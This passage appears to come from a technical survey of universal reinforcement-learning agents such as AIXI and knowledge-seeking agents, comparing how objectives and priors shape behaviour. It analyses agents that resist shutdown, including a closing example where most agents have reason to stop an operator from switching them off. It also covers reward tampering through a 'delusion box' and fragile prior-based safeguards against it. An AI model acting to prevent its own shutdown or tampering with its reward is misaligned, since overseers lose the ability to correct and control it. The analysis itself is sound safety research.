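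Martin and colleagues prove how an agent that knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. For example, an agent that earns 0.6 at every step won't press a button that ends its existence, because pressing it is worth 0. If every reward is reduced by 1, the agent earns −0.4 per step while pressing the button is still worth 0, so it presses the button, even though the change seems only to shift the reward scale.

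Lowering the agent's rewards can make it choose to risk death even while the rewards are all positive. In the perilous world, adding c to both rewards gives the risky policy a value of (2 + c)/3 and the safe one a value of 1 + c. The two are equal at c = −1/2. At c = −0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the risky policy is worth 0.47 while the safe one is worth 0.4. Martin and colleagues accordingly describe the range of rewards as a parameter that sets how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself.

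Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this setting as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Other proposals for such a tripwire need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent might get around, but this one needs no such condition. They concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

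The proposal also relies on the agent representing its own destruction as missing probability. If the agent instead predicts that its input will show a reward of −1 forever after a shutdown, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Martin and colleagues' theory allows for this, since a designer can explicitly add a death state and choose its reward. Wyeth and Hutter find no strong argument that a universal agent would learn to represent a physical shutdown in one of these ways rather than the other.

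Under the Choquet reading, shifting the rewards has no such effect. The worst possible reward shifts along with the others, so adding c to every reward changes the values in the perilous world to 4/3 + c and 1 + c, and the agent takes the risk for every c. The agent also never has a reason to seek the end of its predictions for its own sake, because it assumes the worst possible continuation there.

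### What an agent learns from surviving

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death, and survival biases the estimate. Suppose one hypothesis gives the world a 10% chance of ending at each step, and another is identical except that the world never ends. The agent initially considers the first ten times as likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds by 0.9, so after 22 steps they are 10 × 0.9²² ≈ 0.98, and the agent considers the safe hypothesis slightly more likely. If the risk is real, only about one agent in ten survives this long, and each survivor still faces a 10% risk at the next step.

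Martin and colleagues prove that an agent's odds for a risky world against its safe counterpart can never rise. The only event that would favour the risky world is the agent's death, and the agent can't learn from that. They also show that in a computable world, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at each step tends to zero as long as it survives, whatever the true risk is.

This confidence applies only to the actions the agent actually takes. In one example, one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict the same observations, and their relative odds don't change. AIXI may become sure that it will live forever and still believe that jumping would kill it.

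If the missing probability means ignorance, a hypothesis that leaves 10% of the probability unassigned at each step should lose weight to one that assigns all of it to what the agent then observes, because the first has predicted less well. The agent doesn't underestimate any danger by making this update.

### How closely a machine could approximate these agents

No machine can compute AIXI's choices, but uncomputable quantities differ in how well a machine can approximate them. A program can approximate some from below, producing estimates that only rise and that converge on the true value, so each estimate is a guaranteed minimum. For a limit-computable quantity, the estimates also converge, but they may both rise and fall. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

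Hutter had classed AIXI as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter show that this isn't true in general of AIXI as originally defined. One cause is the condition of surviving forever, which no finite calculation can confirm. They remove it by using a value function that stops adding rewards when the world ends. The other cause is ties. If two actions differ in value, precise enough estimates will eventually show the difference, but if the values are equal, the estimates get closer together without ever proving it. An agent that accepts any policy within some small ε of the best value doesn't have to resolve ties.

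In the table, level 1 means computable and level 2 means limit-computable. Level 3 means limit-computable with an oracle that determines whether any ordinary program halts, and level 4 requires a more powerful oracle. The levels listed are upper bounds.

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agent that knows a computable world without semimeasure loss | 2 | 1 |
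| AIXI, with rewards ending at death | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end (infinite horizon) | 4 | 3 |
| Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents (finite horizon) | 3 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value function defined by the Choquet integral can be approximated from below if u is continuous, never negative and itself approximable from below. The value of the best policy can then be approximated from below too. When utilities are never negative, further computing can only raise the lower bound on the expected utility. For example, if an hour of computing establishes that a reward of 1 has a probability of at least 0.3, the expected reward is at least 0.3.

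Under the death reading, negative rewards change this. If the reward is −1, the estimate starts at 0 and falls as the program finds more probability, for example from −0.3 to −0.45. When all rewards are negative, the value can generally be approximated from above but not from below. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the estimates can move in both directions. The Choquet integral avoids the problem for bounded rewards with computable weights, because the program can start from the worst possible total and add whatever it finds above that. This is a mathematical advantage of the worst-case reading, but Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism and think a better-justified rescaling might be preferable.

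Approximating values from below brings only a modest practical gain. It doesn't improve the second column of the table, because limit-computable values are already enough to find policies within ε of the best, but it can help to prove that AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI, converges on the ideal agent. Updating on a history also tends to make approximation from below impossible, because the update divides by a probability whose estimate is still rising. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can avoid this by choosing its whole policy at the start, because the best policy stays optimal in every situation that the agent has a positive probability of reaching.

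For knowledge-seeking agents, Leike and Hutter use the rescaled prior and prove the bounds in the table only for finite horizons. They expect that the bound for the best policy can't be improved, and that BayesExp isn't limit-computable because it uses exact best policies for both reward and information. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, they therefore construct a version of BayesExp that uses near-best policies for both. This version is limit-computable and, with a suitable schedule of thresholds, keeps the original's weak asymptotic optimality.

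## Changing the objective and changing the prior

A universal agent's planning rule takes the objective and the prior as separate inputs, so a designer can change either one alone. Ring and Orseau changed only the objective and found large differences in behaviour. Changing the prior might affect behaviour just as much, so measuring the influence of the objective requires varying each input while holding the other fixed.

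### Five agents and four options

Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, which it considers equally likely, and can do one of four things:

- pull a lever that turns on a green light in world 1 and a red light in world 2
- watch a screen that always shows the same picture
- watch a noise source that shows one of 256 patterns at random, which amounts to 8 bits
- use a delusion box that displays a reward of 1 and nothing else

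The lever, the screen and the noise source each come with a reward of 0.5. The agent knows how every option works and is unsure only of which world it is in. The model-based agent also names a world after its observation, and its utility is 1 if the name is right. (Its single model treats the identity of the world as a hidden variable.)

| Agent | What it counts | Lever | Screen | Noise | Box | Choice |
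|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | Reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Box |
| Prediction-seeking | Chance of a correct prediction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | Screen or box |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon-KSA) | Expected surprise, in bits | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Noise |
| Information-seeking (KL-KSA) | Expected information gain, in bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lever |
| Model-based | Chance of naming the right world | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Lever |

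The agents have the same beliefs, yet each of the four options is best for at least one agent. The information seeker and the model-based agent agree only because naming the right world requires exactly the knowledge the lever provides. If the model-based agent's utility were instead 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, every option would be worth 0.5 and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever.

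Now change the prior, so that world 1 has a probability of 0.99 and world 2 a probability of 0.01. The information that the agent expects from the lever falls from 1 bit to

0.99 · log(1/0.99) + 0.01 · log(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

None of the five agents changes its choice. The information seeker still pulls the lever because the other three options still give no information. The model-based agent also still pulls it, although doing so now raises its chance of being right only from 0.99 to 1.

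The new prior matters more when the agent must choose between useful options. Suppose a second lever answers an unrelated question. The agent is already 90% sure of the answer, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. The information seeker would pull the first lever under the even prior and the second lever under the uneven one. Similarly, if pulling the first lever reduced the model-based agent's utility by 0.05, the agent would still pull it at even odds but not at 0.99.

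The prior also has little influence in this example, because the agent already knows what each option does. If the reward agent thought the box was more likely than not to give 0, it would leave the box alone. An information seeker that considered only deterministic worlds would watch the noise, because it would count each pattern as 8 bits of information.

### The good enough effect

Outside the toy example, reward agents have to find out what their actions do, and Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that uses a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 every time. The other starts a period without reward that is so long that, if it begins at step t, at most 1/t of the agent's discounted future remains when it ends. Starting such a period at step 1,000 is therefore worth at most 0.001.

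Suppose AIXI went on infinitely many expeditions. It learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, so its estimate of that value at the start of each expedition would shrink to zero. But the world is deterministic, so no observation can lower the world's weight below its initial value w. AIXI could always collect 1/2 per step in that world, so its best plan is always worth at least w/2. This contradicts the shrinking estimate, so AIXI must go on only finitely many expeditions.

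A second world can behave identically up to that point and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that explores. AIXI sees no difference between the two worlds, so it keeps collecting 1/2 and stays 1/2 below the best possible value at every later step. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

The proof covers every prior that gives some weight to each computable environment. The choice of prior affects when the agent stops, but not whether it does. For example, if w is 2^(−20), the agent goes on its last expedition within about two million steps, provided its estimate of its own value is accurate by then.

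Since an information seeker doesn't stop in this way, an agent could seek information until some step t and maximize reward from then on. If t is late enough, the agent's value will be close to the best possible. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent would have to know the true world to tell when t was late enough.

Reward alone is enough in some smaller classes of worlds. One important class is worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also becomes increasingly farsighted, a full round of exploration takes up a vanishing share of the future it cares about, and its value converges to the optimum.

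### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the prior can affect a reward agent far more than when it last explores. For any computable policy π, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows π, almost regardless of what π does.

They first define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior, called the dogmatic prior, mixes the two:

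ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Once normalized, the shares of ν and ξ are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). They never change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then predict the same observations. A deviation is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most

ε/(1 + ε) < ε

If the agent expects more than ε from following π, following π is its only optimal choice. For example, with ε = 0.01, a policy that earns 0.02 per step is enough to keep the agent from trying anything else.

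In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. The theorem doesn't apply once the expected reward from π falls to ε or below, since the agent then loses little reward by deviating from π. An agent that counts only its next reward predicts well in this task whatever its prior, because a hell that comes later doesn't affect its choices.

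A bad prior does much less damage to a system that only predicts than to one that also acts. Solomonoff's predictor receives the next bit whether or not it predicted correctly, so changing the programming language behind its prior adds at most a constant number of errors. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the evidence that would correct its prior.

The dogmatic prior can look moderate when measured by program length. With ε = 0.01, a program for an ordinary language needs only about 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of a description of the ordinary language and π, so it is small when the dogma is simple. A designer could therefore introduce a strong bias through a small change of language.

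Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program comes in 2^m equally weighted versions, one for each set of steps at which the agent's two buttons are swapped. Averaged over these versions, the agent's expected observations don't depend on which buttons it presses, so every policy earns the same expected reward. Likewise, the objective stops mattering for agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or improbable observations, since their utilities depend only on observations and the probabilities assigned to them. This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic one, because every program has to be longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

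*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a third construction, which affects AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only after proving that the program never overestimates the value it will achieve. The construction uses a language whose interpreter also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and reports an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and every program runs as before. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program, and so runs none. Here even the probabilities stay the same, and only the description of the language changes.

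These results also affect the scale of intelligence on which Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the top, because the scale uses a universal prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale that uses a different prior. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scale's universal prior is chosen to favor it.

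One can object that nobody would choose such a language, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. One could require that short programs be able to translate a language to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting each language according to how easily others simulate it, but found that no stable set of weights exists. In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter settles for a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors.

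An exploration rule protects the agent better than a careful choice of language. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp's long-run guarantee holds for any language, but that the agent must eventually test the dogma, which is risky if the dogma is true.

### A prior that keeps the agent out of the box

Leike and Hutter don't discuss the delusion box, but their theorem applies to it. Let π be a policy that does the intended task and never tampers, suppose it earns an expected 0.5 per step, and let ε be 0.01. Under the dogmatic prior for π, using the box is worth at most 0.0099, so the reward agent does its task.

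This is compatible with Ring and Orseau's argument, which requires the agent to think the box is likely enough to work. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent never becomes that confident, because it could learn that the box works only by tampering.

This prior is a fragile safeguard. The agent's objective still favours the box, so it may try tampering if the expected reward from honest work drops below 0.01. One accidental use of the box would also refute the belief in hell, because the agent would receive 1 where ν predicted 0. The designer also has to write π in full, which makes AIXI unnecessary if π does the task well.

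A more modest prior could predict hell only after actions on a list of tampering actions, and otherwise leave the agent free to plan. The calculation is the same, with the best honest policy in place of π. The designer would no longer have to know how to do the task, but would need the list, which Everitt and Hutter consider hard to write.

### Both changes in a maze

The browser program AIXIJS lets users compare the two kinds of change in a small world. Aslanides and colleagues ran a reward agent in the 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser. The agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, lost 10 points for bumping into one, and simulated 600 possible futures before each move.

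The agent's objective stayed the same while its model changed. With the model that allows exactly one dispenser, it stayed at the dispenser once it found it. With the model that treats every tile independently, it still considered better dispensers possible and sometimes left to look for them. It explored more of the maze and earned more on average than with the first model. With either model, it had almost stopped exploring by about step 150. In a 20 × 20 maze, a reward agent settled for a poor dispenser and missed a better one, much as the good enough effect would suggest.

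A stronger bias can also help. One agent always acted on the simplest hypothesis that still fitted its observations, and simpler hypotheses in effect placed the dispenser closer to the start. In mazes with a fully reliable dispenser, this agent did significantly better than the one that considered all locations equally likely, which often went deep into the maze before it finished checking nearby tiles. The advantage should depend on the dispenser being close to the start.

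Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary reward agent in these short runs, even though it has the long-run guarantee that AIXI lacks. It picked one possible location at a time, went there, and waited for the rest of its planning period. If the location was more than six steps away, it couldn't plan a route. A horizon of ten steps and an equal time limit per move reduced the gap but didn't close it.

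For the knowledge-seeking agents, the exploration scores in Aslanides's thesis allow a direct comparison of the two changes:

| Change | Held fixed | Gain in share of maze visited |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: Shannon-KSA to KL-KSA | Model with one dispenser | 11 points |
| Objective: Shannon-KSA to KL-KSA | Model with independent tiles | 26 points |
| Model: one dispenser to independent tiles | Shannon-KSA | 7 points |
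| Model: one dispenser to independent tiles | Square-KSA | 21 points |
| Model: one dispenser to independent tiles | KL-KSA | 22 points |

Neither changing the objective nor changing the prior consistently has the larger effect, and the effect of each depends on the other. Shannon-KSA gains the least from the richer model, perhaps because it is drawn to the random dispenser. These effect sizes apply only to these two models and this maze, and a dogmatic prior could make the effect of the model arbitrarily large.

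### One kind of agent with many utility functions?

One could object that the comparison of objectives has no real content, because there is only one kind of agent and its various names are just labels for different ways of assigning numbers to histories. Aslanides and colleagues remark that knowledge-seeking agents, when implemented in a program, differ from the reward agent only in their utility functions. Hibbard's model-based utility function also assigns a number to each history.

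The formal point is correct. Without the naming step, the world with the lever has 2 + 1 + 256 + 1 = 260 possible one-step histories, and any list of 260 numbers between 0 and 1 is a utility function. A list with 1 for the screen and 0 for everything else produces an agent that watches the screen. So knowing that an agent maximizes utility over histories tells us almost nothing about what it will do. The dogmatic prior is a similar example for beliefs, since almost any policy is optimal for a reward agent with some universal prior.

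The names are informative because each one restricts what the utility function can depend on. The reward agent's utility depends on a single number that the box can overwrite. The information seeker's utility depends on changes in its beliefs, which the box can't produce by displaying a number the agent chose.

The objective and the prior aren't always separate. The knowledge-seeking utilities contain the prior, and Hibbard's agent uses its prior to choose the model that determines its utility. More generally, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that the two can be hard to tell apart in agents that choose a complete policy in advance. Such an agent adds up probability times utility over the possible worlds, so raising a world's probability has the same effect as raising the utilities in it. An agent that bets on world 1 may consider it nine times as likely as world 2, or it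 may consider them equally likely and care nine times as much about winning in world 1.

The dogmatic prior has a counterpart of this kind. The dogmatic prior makes the agent believe that deviating from π leads to hell, but a designer could instead keep the ordinary prior and assign zero utility to every history that deviates from π. Both agents follow π as long as they expect some reward from it. They behave differently if something makes them deviate by accident. The first agent receives a normal reward, learns that hell doesn't exist, and starts to plan like ordinary AIXI. The second agent has no reason to prefer any action, because its history already deviates and every possible future therefore has zero utility. An observer who sees only obedient behaviour can't distinguish the two agents, even though evidence can correct the first agent's belief but not the second agent's fixed utility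 function.

### Could rewards express the other objectives?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. If so, the right rewards could perhaps turn a reward agent into any of the other agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on the meaning of "goals" and "purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference among probability distributions over histories and works out exactly when the hypothesis holds.

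Their first four conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that these exclude goals whose outcomes can't be compared or can't be measured on a common scale. That may be a serious restriction on human goals, but universal agents meet all four conditions because they already maximize expected utility.

Given the four conditions, some reward always works. If t is the latest step, meaning an action and an observation together, the reward for it can be

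r = u(ht) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But calculating them can require a complete memory of the history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues prove that the preference must also meet a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for all histories A and B,

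u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here tA is the history A with step t placed before it, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. Placing t before two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it must do so by the same factor for every pair of histories.

A goal-seeking agent whose goal is a single observation meets this condition. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. γ is 1/2 for an ordinary step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal, so nothing after that step counts.

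An information seeker does not. Let t be the step in which it pulls the lever and sees the green light, under the even prior. Compare three possible next steps:

| Next step | Information if it comes first | Total information if it follows t |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the same lever and see green | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Watch the screen | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Pull a different lever that answers a new 1-bit question | 1 bit | 2 bits |

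The same lever is worth 1 bit more than the screen at first and no more than the screen after t, so γ(t) would have to be 0. The different lever is worth 1 bit more than the screen in both cases, so γ(t) would have to be 1. Since γ(t) cannot be both, no reward that depends only on the latest step can express this agent's objective.

A designer who observed the agent's beliefs could still calculate its information gain and send that number as a reward. Bowling and colleagues allow for rewards based on what the designer observes. But the delusion box could rewrite the number before the agent received it. In the world with the uneven prior, the lever would earn a reward of 0.08 and the box would still display 1, so the reward agent would use the box. KL-KSA calculates its own information gain, so it would pull the lever. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives can therefore behave differently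 from one that has the objective itself, even if the reward expresses that objective perfectly.

### Do different objectives lead to the same behaviour?

Another objection is that the agents' different objectives may have little effect on what they do. Almost any agent must survive to achieve its objective, and Ring and Orseau argue that a reward agent with a delusion box comes to act like a survival agent. If every agent puts survival first, their behavior may rarely reveal how their objectives differ.

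We can test this by giving the five agents ten steps and adding an open door. An agent can use its first step to close the door, which makes it safe but gains it nothing else. If it leaves the door open, it can use that step as it likes, but it then has a 1/2 chance of losing its program and everything that would have followed.

| Agent | Closes the door first | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | 9 | 5.5 |
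| Prediction-seeking | 9 | 5.5 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon-KSA) | 72 bits | 44 bits |
| Information-seeking (KL-KSA) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model-based | 9 | 5.5 |

Four of the five agents close the door, so their first step doesn't reveal which objective they have. On the second step, the reward agent goes to the box, Shannon-KSA to the noise source and the model-based agent to the lever. KL-KSA is indifferent to the door because it can get its one bit immediately and has no use for the other nine steps. If there were ten levers that each answered a separate 1-bit question, it would close the door too, because it would then get 9 bits instead of 5.5.

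The agents value survival only for what it lets them do later. If the door opened again after every step, an agent would have to spend all its time closing it to stay safe. A survival agent would do that, but the four agents that closed the door before would ignore it and go straight to their preferred options.

The shared first step may still matter more to other people than what the agents do afterwards. If the open door represents an operator who can switch the agent off, four of these five agents have a reason to stop the operator, including the one that gets utility only for naming the right world.
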